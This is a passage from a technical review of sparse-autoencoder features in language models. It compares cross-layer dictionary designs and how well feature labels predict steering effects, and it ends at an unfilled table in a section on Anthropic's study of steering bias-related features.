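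A direction can also become less accurate at later layers, because the direction that represents a concept can change between layers. If the right direction at a later layer, d′, has a cosine of 0.9 with the original, adding one unit of the original gives 0.9 units along d′ and 0.44 units at right angles to it. With a cosine of 0.5, the unwanted part is 0.87 units, which is larger than the useful 0.5. Laptev and colleagues used a cosine cut-off of 0.5 for their chains when promoting themes, so two neighbouring features in a chain could differ by this much. The coefficient also needs adjusting, because typical activation norms vary between layers.

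There is little direct evidence on how much these differences matter for SAE features. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied the layer that supplied a steering vector separately from the layer that received it, and tested several ways of building the vector, including from SAE features. But its scores are the best over all combinations of layers and strengths, so they don't show how much less effective a direction is when applied at a layer other than its own.

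Laptev and colleagues found that the best layer for steering sometimes differed from the layer where they had found the original feature. For a theme about research methods, features at layer 5 worked best, although all ten starting features came from layer 12 or later. However, they hadn't tuned the settings properly, and they steered layer 5 with its own matched features, not with directions from the later layers. A more direct test would compare the original direction with its match at the same layer and relative strength. If the original worked just as well, matching features before steering at a nearby layer would be largely unnecessary.

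## Dictionaries that share one index across layers

Matching features after training is unreliable, so some researchers train a single dictionary on several layers at once. Each index then applies at every layer the dictionary covers, but what it refers to there depends on the design.

| Design | Reads from | Feature activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Each layer separately | One per layer | The same at every layer |
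| Crosscoder | All its layers together | One for all layers | A different one for each layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One fixed layer | One, from that layer | A different one for each MLP output from that layer on |
| RouteSAE | One layer per token, which a router selects | One, from the selected layer | The same at every layer |

### Cross-layer superposition

Ordinary superposition spreads a concept over many neurons in one layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) argue that a model may also spread a concept over several layers, in cross-layer superposition. Two neighbouring layers work almost in parallel, because they read nearly the same vector and the residual stream sums what they write, though the later layer can also read the earlier one's output. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps,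 it could easily split one step between two layers. For example, the MLP at layer 5 might write 60% of "cat" and the MLP at layer 6 the other 40%. An SAE trained on either output alone would find only part of the concept.

A simpler reason to share a dictionary is that concepts persist in the residual stream. Suppose two concepts are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third concept that is present at the last three of those layers. Perfect per-layer SAEs would learn 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, most of them copies, while a perfect crosscoder would learn three, one per concept.

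### The multi-layer SAE and the crosscoder

Write xₗ for a token's activation vector at layer l. The equations for feature i are:

| | Multi-layer SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | wᵢ · (xₗ − b) | Σₗ wᵢₗ · xₗ + bᵢ |
| Feature activation | fᵢ(xₗ) = the pre-activation if it is positive and among the k largest, otherwise 0 | fᵢ = ReLU(pre-activation) |
| Reconstruction at layer l | b + Σᵢ fᵢ(xₗ) dᵢ | bₗ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₗ |

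*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) introduces the multi-layer SAE, an ordinary TopK SAE trained on vectors from every layer. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so a 12-layer model supplies 12 examples per token. The input does not include which layer the vector came from.

A crosscoder instead takes the vectors from all the layers together and rebuilds all of them from one set of feature activations. Its loss is

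Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖

The penalty on a feature grows with the norm of its decoder direction at every layer. Training therefore tends to shrink the direction at layers where the feature doesn't help, and the norm ‖dᵢₗ‖ indicates how much of the feature is present at layer l.

To compare the two designs, suppose a model represents "cat" at three successive layers as x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (2, 0) and x₃ = (0, 2). The concept gets stronger between layers 1 and 2 and changes direction between layers 2 and 3. All biases are zero.

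Suppose feature 7 in the multi-layer SAE has (1, 0) as both its encoder row and its decoder direction. Its activations at the three layers are 1, 2 and 0. Reconstructing x₃ requires another feature, say feature 12, with the direction (0, 1) and activations of 0, 0 and 2. The same concept therefore has index 7 at the first two layers and index 12 at the third.

In the crosscoder, feature 7 can cover all three layers. If its encoder rows are (0.2, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and its decoder directions are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), then its single activation is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1, and all three reconstructions are exact.

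In another text, attention brings "cat" to the token only just before layer 3, so x₁ and x₂ are zero and x₃ is still (0, 2). The multi-layer SAE represents this correctly with feature 12. The crosscoder feature gets an activation of 0.4 and reconstructs the vectors as (0.4, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). This reconstruction is too small at layer 3 and nonzero at layers 1 and 2, where the concept is absent. A crosscoder feature can scale its pattern across layers but can't change it, so a concept that arrives at a different layer needs a new index. In the multi-layer SAE, a concept needs a new index when its direction changes.

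A multi-layer SAE treats features at two layers as the same if they share a direction, and a crosscoder treats them as the same if they are active on the same tokens. Both are also among the criteria for feature matching.

### How many layers a feature spans

Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active. To check, they treated each feature's activations as a distribution over layers and measured the variance of that distribution. For example, a feature that is active only at layer 3 on half its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 9 over all tokens, but 0 on any single token.

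"Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs" studies multi-layer SAEs trained mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which one feature was active averaged 54–88% of the variance for all features together. On a single token, it was only about 1–10% of the feature's overall variance. A typical feature was therefore active at a wide range of layers across different texts, but at only one or a few layers on any given token.

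One possible reason is that concepts change direction between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into the final layer's coordinates. If all concepts rotated together between layers, the maps should have made features span more layers. Instead, the 54–88% figure fell to about 37–41%, although features spread over somewhat more layers on single tokens. Individual concepts may still change direction differently from one another, which one map per layer can't undo.

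The TopK rule may also shorten a feature's span, since a feature can drop out at a layer just because other features have larger pre-activations there.

Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary contained near-copies of a feature for different layers. They found far fewer pairs of similar decoder directions than in an artificial dictionary of noisy copies. Copies that point in similar directions are therefore unlikely, but the check would miss a pair like features 7 and 12 in the example, whose cosine similarity is 0.

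Crosscoders give more direct evidence that directions change. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all the residual-stream layers of an 18-layer model and plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features. Most features' norms peaked at one layer and fell on either side, often gradually, and many features had a substantial norm at most or all layers. Their decoder directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but drifted considerably even where the norm stayed high. In a related experiment on a single MLP, features present both before and after it often had quite different directions in the two places. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features, changing only their direction.

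The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A crosscoder feature has the same pattern of norms on every token, so the plots can't show whether a concept is present at fewer layers on a particular token. Lindsey and colleagues also describe their results as preliminary and give no average span.

A wide span doesn't prove cross-layer superposition either, because one layer might produce the concept and the next might only amplify it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect amplification. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, and later layers rescale their input, so a concept that stays at a fixed strength gradually becomes weaker in that input. The model therefore has to keep amplifying any concept that later layers use.

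### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, whereas an SAE rebuilds the vector it was given. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₑₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ W_d(m→l) aₘ, summed over all layers m up to and including l

Here aₗ contains the activations of the features whose encoders read from layer l, ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l, and W_d(m→l) contains the decoder directions from features at layer m to that output. Identifying a feature still requires specifying the layer its encoder reads from.

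The decoder directions represent what the feature adds at each layer, not what the stream contains. Suppose MLPs make both changes in the "cat" example. A feature that reads (1, 0) at layer 1 would write (1, 0) to the first MLP's output and (−2, 2) to the second's. Adding these outputs to the stream changes it from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 2).

Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly to every layer up to the last, and most fell in between. The main benefit was simpler explanations of the model's outputs. On the 18-layer model, the average chain of features from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders with the same total number of features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step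 path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features at layer 1.

But a single feature that writes to many layers can hide computation that the model performs. In the same example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer version left out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so. A cross-layer feature can therefore match the model's behaviour even if the model recomputes the concept along the way.

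### RouteSAE

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, use one TopK SAE for several layers but give it only one layer's vector per token. A small router adds up the vectors from all the candidate layers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix. A softmax turns the results into a probability for each layer. The SAE then receives

p × x

where x is the vector from the most probable layer and p is that layer's probability. An index refers to one direction, as in a multi-layer SAE, but the feature has an activation only at the selected layer. Because the vector is multiplied by p, the activation also depends on the router's confidence. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the same vector reaches the SAE at half its former size.

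The router picks one layer for all the features on a token. If "cat" is strongest at layer 5 and "happy" at layer 10, the SAE can't read both where they are strongest.

RouteSAE's router, given the middle half of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's layers, chose the shallowest and deepest of them most often. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how many layers each feature spans. With 64 active features, RouteSAE found 22.5% more features that met Shi and colleagues' criteria for interpretability than the baseline SAEs did, and GPT-4o rated a sample of its features 22.3% higher. But random routing also scored better than a TopK SAE trained at one layer, and sometimes found more features than RouteSAE. Part of the gain seems to come from training on several layers, regardless of how well the router chooses.

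### The cost of sharing

Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE of the same size for each layer, because both process the same number of vectors. Lawson and colleagues found that the multi-layer SAE's reconstructions were comparable to those of single-layer SAEs on the three smallest Pythia models, although it had far fewer features in total. Its reconstructions were worse on larger models from other families, leaving 21% of the variance unexplained on Gemma 2 2B and 30% on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 8–11% on Pythia. Replacing one layer's vector with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.40–0.57 on Pythia and by 1.48 on Gemma.

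A crosscoder needs a separate encoder row and decoder direction for each feature at every layer, so a crosscoder with F features takes as much compute to train as a full set of per-layer SAEs with F features each. Lindsey and colleagues found that it achieved a much lower loss than per-layer SAEs with the same total number of features, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. When they restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, and no width offered a particularly good trade-off.

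Cross-layer transcoders have more decoder weights than separate transcoders, by a factor of about half the number of layers. But they need fewer features, and Ameisen and colleagues found that they perform at least as well for the same compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku 21.7%. When the 18-layer model's MLPs were replaced with its largest transcoder, it chose the same next token as before on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

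RouteSAE's only overhead is the router's small matrix. Shi and colleagues report that its reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions less than a TopK SAE's did. But the TopK SAE always replaced the vector at layer 11, while RouteSAE replaced the vector at whichever layer the router chose. They also say that deeper layers are harder to reconstruct, so some of RouteSAE's advantage may come from choosing easier layers.

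### Steering one vector or a set of vectors

With a multi-layer SAE, a researcher can add the same decoder direction at any layer, after adjusting for that layer's scale. If αdᵢ is added at every layer, the additions accumulate in the residual stream, as they do with matched features. Clamping mostly avoids this. If clamping raises the feature activation to c at one layer, the encoder should already give a value near c at the next, so there is little left to add. This works only while the concept keeps the same direction across layers. Lawson and colleagues don't report any steering tests.

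Shi and colleagues steered with RouteSAE by clamping a feature to 20 and replacing the model's vector with the altered reconstruction, which also discards the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Clamping a feature for the Olympics made the replies about the Olympics whatever the question, and clamping one for phrases such as "do everything possible" made them more determined. These are two selected examples without scores, so they don't show whether RouteSAE's features steer better than those of an ordinary SAE.

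A crosscoder feature has one decoder vector per layer, but adding each vector at its own layer can produce the wrong shifts. In the "cat" example, raising the activation by 1 should shift the stream by (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) at the three layers. If the model carries each addition forward unchanged, adding all three vectors instead gives shifts of (1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The correct additions in that case are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−2, 2), which are the vectors the cross-layer transcoder writes. But if the model responds to the first addition as it would to a real "cat", its MLPs will make the later changes, and adding them again counts them twice. We can't tell from the dictionary alone which will happen.

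Another option is to run the model unsteered, record its vectors, and then set the vector at each steered layer to its recorded value plus the intended shift. If this is done at every token, each steered layer overwrites the effects of the earlier ones, so steering with the whole set has the same effect as steering with one vector at the last of those layers.

Shi and colleagues argue that crosscoders are impractical for controlled steering because each feature has one activation that combines all the layers. This makes it hard to clamp a feature at a single layer, but additive steering doesn't need the feature's activation. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applies ordinary additive steering to a reasoning model, adding a crosscoder's decoder direction at layer 15 only, on the last prompt token and every generated token. The coefficient scales with the norm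 of each activation vector.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting in cross-layer transcoders with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers, and change the recorded outputs in that range by the feature's decoder directions times the desired change in its activation.
3. Hold those outputs fixed, and let the model run normally from the end of the range.

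The model can't react to the change within the range, so the result depends on where the range ends. Ameisen and colleagues also held the attention patterns fixed, so their experiments exclude any effect of steering on what the model attends to.

Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 to the sum 36 + 59. Reversing the sign of the activations in a group of features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the ones column, while the tens digit stayed the same. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. These results show that the features affect the calculation, though the exact answers are hard to predict. As in the earlier Claude experiments, the changes often had to be larger than natural ones. Setting a feature to zero frequently had too little effect, possibly because the transcoder captures only part of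 the mechanism. Other researchers can run similar interventions with the open library *circuit-tracer*.

Steering with a cross-layer feature still requires choosing which token to steer. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested six open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on rhyming poems, suppressing features for the expected rhyme and adding features for a different one at one token position at a time. In each of seven cases, only one position had any effect, with increases ranging from 3.8-fold to about 10-million-fold. In six cases this was the last token of the prompt. Even at the best position, the steering changed the model's behaviour in only two of the seven cases.

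Whether steering several layers helps at all is also unsettled. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that adding ordinary steering vectors for a language at several layers together worked no better than at one layer. It attributes this to repeated changes pushing the activations too far from their normal range. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) cites more recent successes with several or even all layers. None of this work tests a shared index directly. A direct test would compare a crosscoder's layer-specific directions with a single direction reused at every layer, holding the total change to the model's output equal.

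## What a feature responds to and what it causes

A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it, which is its input-side meaning. Someone who steers with the feature needs to know its output-side meaning, which is how the model's output changes when they add the feature's decoder direction. The two meanings matched for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Other features respond to one kind of text but cause the model to write another. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes feature 12904 in a layer 12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. This feature is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. In the same dictionary, steering with a feature for the word "say" makes the model write "hello" more often.

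Both results make sense for a model that predicts the next token. Information that the current token is the month in a date mainly helps predict what comes after it, which is often a year. If a researcher adds the direction that carries this information to an unrelated token, the later layers predict a year there too.

### Why training allows a mismatch

Both terms of the SAE loss, reconstruction error and sparsity, depend only on the activation vectors and the SAE's own weights, so training never involves the model's later layers. But those layers determine what steering does. For a small coefficient α, adding αdᵢ changes the log-probability of a token by about

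α(g · dᵢ)

where g is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the activation vector. Each entry of g gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in one coordinate.

If the gradient is (−1, 0) for the token "cat" and (2, 0) for the token "purrs", adding the "cat" direction (1, 0) makes the model less likely to write "cat" and more likely to write "purrs". If you altered the later layers to swap the two gradients, steering would have the opposite effect. The activation vectors at the SAE's layer would stay the same on every training text, and so would the SAE.

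There is still some reason to expect a feature's effects to match what it responds to. The language model's training shapes early and late layers together, so the residual stream should mostly hold information that later layers use. However, the SAE loss favours directions that explain a lot of variance, even though they may have little effect on the output.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that even records of both feature activations and model outputs can't determine the effect of steering if the steering vector points in a direction along which the recorded activation vectors never varied. For example, suppose the second coordinate was 0 in every recorded vector. The formulas 2x₁ and 2x₁ + 5x₂ would fit the recorded outputs equally well, but adding the "happy" direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the first by 1.2 and the second by 5.2. More varied texts would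 reduce this uncertainty, but a feature could still correlate with an output only because it tends to be active alongside the feature that causes it.

The same paper tested how much this matters on four pairs of models and SAEs. It removed one feature at a time and compared two predictions of whether the correct answer would become more or less likely. Predictions from the gradient had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear fit between the feature's reading and the output. The linear fit used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens, and the paper counted those predictions as wrong. The low figures therefore include many missed effects and don't mean that the fit usually predicted the opposite of what happened.

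### Labels from activating texts

To label a feature automatically, researchers usually follow a procedure known as MaxAct:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and record the feature's activation on each token.
2. Select the texts with the highest activations, sometimes with a few from lower ranges.
3. Ask another language model to describe what activates the feature in these texts.

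The resulting label can be wrong even about which inputs activate the feature. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert compared two features, one active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Each label was accurate when read alone, but the comparison showed that the first feature covered words beginning with "sta" except "state", which is an arbitrary boundary rather than a concept.

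*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a feature labeled "references to coffee" that actually responds to the token "coff". Steering with the feature also affects "coff", so what it responds to matches what it causes, and the label is wrong about both. Features with the same label at other layers behaved differently.

### Descriptions from the output side

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to describe a feature by its effect. Both produce a list of tokens for another language model to summarise.

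**VocabProj** projects the decoder direction onto the vocabulary. It applies the model's final normalisation to dᵢ and multiplies the result by W_U, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for each token:

scores = W_U · LayerNorm(dᵢ)

Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix gives each token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. The method needs only this one multiplication, but it leaves out everything that later layers do in response to the direction, and it works less well in early layers.

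TokenChange runs the model on 32 short passages with and without the feature clamped to a high value, then lists the tokens whose scores changed most on average. The list therefore reflects how later layers respond to the clamped feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it causes. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had higher activations on average. For the output test, a judge model was given three sets of texts, one from steering with the feature and two from steering with random features, and had to pick the set that fitted the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

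MaxAct did better than either output-side method on the input test and worse on the output test. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests. Even so, the judge picked the right texts only about 66% of the time for residual-stream features and 45–50% for MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the test may explain some of these failures.

They also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand:

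- In 41% of cases the two were similar.
- In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description.
- In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together. One feature of this kind responds to competition in business and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".
- In 13% there was no clear relation.

The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the share of similar pairs is probably lower among features in general.

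Output-side descriptions also helped activate features that seemed dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the output descriptions of features with no recorded activations on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. This shows that a MaxAct label depends on which texts the researchers searched. It doesn't show that the features are active on ordinary text, because most successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token.

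### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses two metrics to distinguish what a feature responds to from what it causes. Both use the feature's projected tokens, the 20 tokens with the highest scores when the decoder direction is projected onto the vocabulary, as in VocabProj.

The input score measures whether the feature is active on those same tokens. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each on which the feature is most active. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are among the 20 projected tokens.

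The output score measures whether steering promotes the projected tokens. It uses the neutral prompt "In my experience," and adds the decoder direction with a coefficient of ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. Among the 20 projected tokens, let t be the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token, with rank r and probability p. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the increase due to steering in

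(1 − r/V) × p

A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th, so in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1. In practice, the output score is the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked projected token.

Three Gemma 2 features show how the scores work:

| Layer/index | Top projected token | Input score | Output score | Steered text |
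|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9508 | primary | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Repeats "school" at high strength |
| 18/6820 | contact | 0.87 | 0.22 | Repeats "lenses" |
| 22/8827 | hair | 0 | 0.81 | A coherent sentence about a girl's hair |

Steering with the "primary" feature also promotes the word that usually follows "primary". The "contact" feature works the same way, but it also gets a fairly high output score because "lenses" happens to be among its 20 projected tokens.

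Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, judging by a scatter plot, but the paper gives no percentage.

Features that score high on both input and output should be rare almost by definition. Such a feature must be active on certain words and also promote some of those words, or others with similar projections, as the next token, but text rarely repeats a word immediately. A feature that responds to all kinds of text about weddings and makes the model write about weddings would have matching meanings, but could still get a low input score if its most active tokens weren't among the 20. This may be why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found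 similar descriptions so often. A low output score also doesn't mean that steering has no effect. The "primary" feature clearly promotes "school", which the score doesn't count.

### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues then tested whether output scores identify good features for steering. They steered each feature on 50 neutral openings and counted how many of its projected tokens appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average count was 0.5–0.6 before filtering and 1.1–1.4 among features with output scores above 0.9. Removing random features made no significant difference. Selecting features only by late layer raised the average to about 0.8, so the output score adds information beyond depth. But some improvement is unsurprising because the score and the test use the same 20 projected tokens.

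A better test used AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, in which a language model rates the steered text for the intended concept, fluency and relevance to the user's instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 had these effects:

| Layer | SAE score reported by AxBench | Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | Arad and colleagues, filtered |
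|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement uses AxBench's reported scores as the baseline. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The higher average also covers fewer concepts. If the only feature for a concept fails the filter, the researcher learns not to use it but still has no good way to steer towards that concept. (How SAE steering ranks against other methods is a separate question.)

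### Measuring effects by re-encoding the text

The output score covers one next-token prediction. Chalnev and colleagues measure the effect on longer texts and describe it in terms of SAE features:

1. Generate 896 texts of 32 tokens each while steering, and a comparison set without steering.
2. Pass each finished text back through the model up to layer 12 and encode its activation vectors with the SAE.
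3. Average each feature's activation over all tokens, and subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.

The result is a vector with one entry for each of the dictionary's 16,384 features. Only the text goes back into the model, so a feature's value rises only if steering changed what the model wrote. Reading the SAE during the steered run would instead pick up the steering vector itself.

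Steering with the month feature raised, among others, a feature about the number two by 1.38 and features for the last digit of a year and the third digit of a year such as 2015 by 0.98 each. Steering with a wedding feature raised that feature itself by 2.35 and one for wedding invitations by 2.42. The largest increases are not always informative. The month feature's largest effect was on a feature with no clear pattern that is active on 45% of tokens.

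### Aiming a vector at a feature's effect

If the decoder direction for London doesn't make the model write about London, perhaps some other direction does. Chalnev and colleagues search for one with a method called SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS). They measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE at the same layer. For each vector, they chose the coefficient that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. They then fitted a linear map from a steering vector x, scaled to norm 1, to its effects:

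ŷ = xM + b

Column j of M, written Mⱼ, predicts the effect on feature j. Apart from the constant b, the predicted effect is x · Mⱼ, which is largest for a norm-1 vector when x points along Mⱼ. The vector b holds changes that occur whatever the steering direction, such as more activity in features that are active on much of the text. To counteract these, the method subtracts the direction Mb:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

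It then scales s to norm 1. This formula doesn't explicitly prevent effects on other features, but Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the choice of coefficients does so indirectly. A direction that disrupts many features raises the loss quickly, so it gets a small coefficient, and its measured effect on feature j is small too. A more direct method, which uses the pseudoinverse of M to find a direction that should change only feature j, did much worse.

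They compared three kinds of steering vector on nine topics. GPT-4o mini rated how well each text covered the topic and how coherent it was, and the final score was the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the scores at the best steering strength for each topic:

| Model and topic | Decoder direction | Difference of averages | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 |
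| Gemma 2 2B, wedding | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all nine topics | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all nine topics | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

SAE-TS's advantage is less consistent than its overall scores suggest. On the larger model, it lost on four of the nine topics to the difference of averages, the kind of vector that Templeton and colleagues compared with Claude's features. The tests also used short continuations from models without chat training, and SAE-TS can target only concepts that have a feature in the dictionary.

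The dictionary had a feature that activated on text about London, but the direction that made the model write about London was not that feature's decoder direction. At very high steering strengths, the SAE-TS vector produced text about London fashion and art exhibitions. Since this vector was built from measured effects, the result counts against Laptev and colleagues' view that the fashion theme comes from a London feature's earlier meaning.

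### Whether a two-sided label is enough

One reply is that the labels are incomplete, and a good label should describe both what a feature responds to and what it causes. The month feature's label could read "active on the month in a date, promotes years". The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues support this, since combined descriptions did best on both tests.

A label that covers both what a feature responds to and what it causes works only if the feature's effects are stable enough to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B on many prompts and compared how all the token scores changed. Few features changed the scores in the same direction every time. Features related to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more structured effects, but these usually varied along several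 directions. Features related to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had effects with no simple pattern.

Those operation features still affect the model's answers. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new example. Removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. No list of promoted tokens can describe these features, because the right token depends on the prompt. A description of the operation, such as "helps find the matching example", might work, but VocabProj can't produce one from a fixed direction, and TokenChange averages over unrelated passages.

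Hoang and colleagues removed features at their natural strength, whereas steering often adds a feature at several times its maximum activation. Such a large addition may have more uniform effects because it overwhelms the context. But *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found that the effect can also change as the coefficient grows. Even an accurate two-sided label may therefore hold only for a range of strengths.

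### When an input-side label is enough

Monitoring depends on what a feature responds to. *Steering LLMs?* treats SAE features as linear probes whose labels nobody specified in advance, and a probe only needs to detect its concept. The re-encoding method of Chalnev and colleagues also relies on input-side labels, because it uses features to describe finished text. The labels must still be accurate, and the "state" and "coff" cases show that we can't assume they are.

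Input-side labels are also useful for shortlisting features to steer with, but not for making the final choice. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that selecting the features with the highest activation statistics was not the best strategy.

An input-side label is probably a better guide to steering for topics than for single words, because a text about weddings usually stays on weddings, while the word "January" is rarely followed by another month. London is an exception, a topic whose decoder direction scored 0.006. It is safest to test each shortlisted feature. The output score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or five minutes for a shortlist of 50 and 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384.

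## When a direction counts as a unit of control

A high output score shows that a feature's decoder direction promotes certain tokens after one short prompt. To control a model with that direction, you also need to know what it does at other strengths, on other tasks and together with other features. Researchers have no agreed definition of a controllable unit, but it could require any of these conditions:

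1. **The direction changes the intended behaviour.** Steering with a bridge feature makes the model write about bridges.
2. **The change grows with the coefficient.** It needn't be proportional, but a larger coefficient shouldn't reverse it.
3. **Other behaviour stays intact.** The model still answers unrelated questions as well as before.
4. **The text stays coherent.**
5. **A random direction of equal size doesn't do the same.** If it does, the effect comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.
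6. **Features combine predictably.** Knowing what two features do separately is enough to predict what they do together.

A single demonstration, such as Golden Gate Claude, tests whether the direction changes the intended behaviour and whether the text is coherent at that strength. Testing the other conditions requires more coefficients, unrelated tasks, random directions or further features. How much each condition matters depends on the behaviour. A random direction would rarely make a model claim to be a bridge, so a random-direction control adds little in that case. The control is much more useful when the outcome is a wrong answer or a lower refusal rate, which almost any disturbance might cause.

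### Anthropic's study of social-bias features

In October 2024, Anthropic followed up the Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations by measuring the effects of steering with 29 features related to social bias and political views, one at a time, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The researchers cite Templeton and colleagues for the method, so a strength of 5 presumably means five times the feature's maximum activation. They measured general ability with MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a test of reliance on stereotypes, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

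MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. PubMedQA gave similar results. Some of the best-known Claude demonstrations used higher values, including 10 for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the range may not apply to features beyond those 29.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of steering a feature too far. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. With a feature for awareness of gender bias steered at 5, the model completed the sentence and added a comment about gender in nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and wrote about women in elementary teaching.

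Inside the usable range, steering changed the intended answers but also others. These are the changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

| Feature | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
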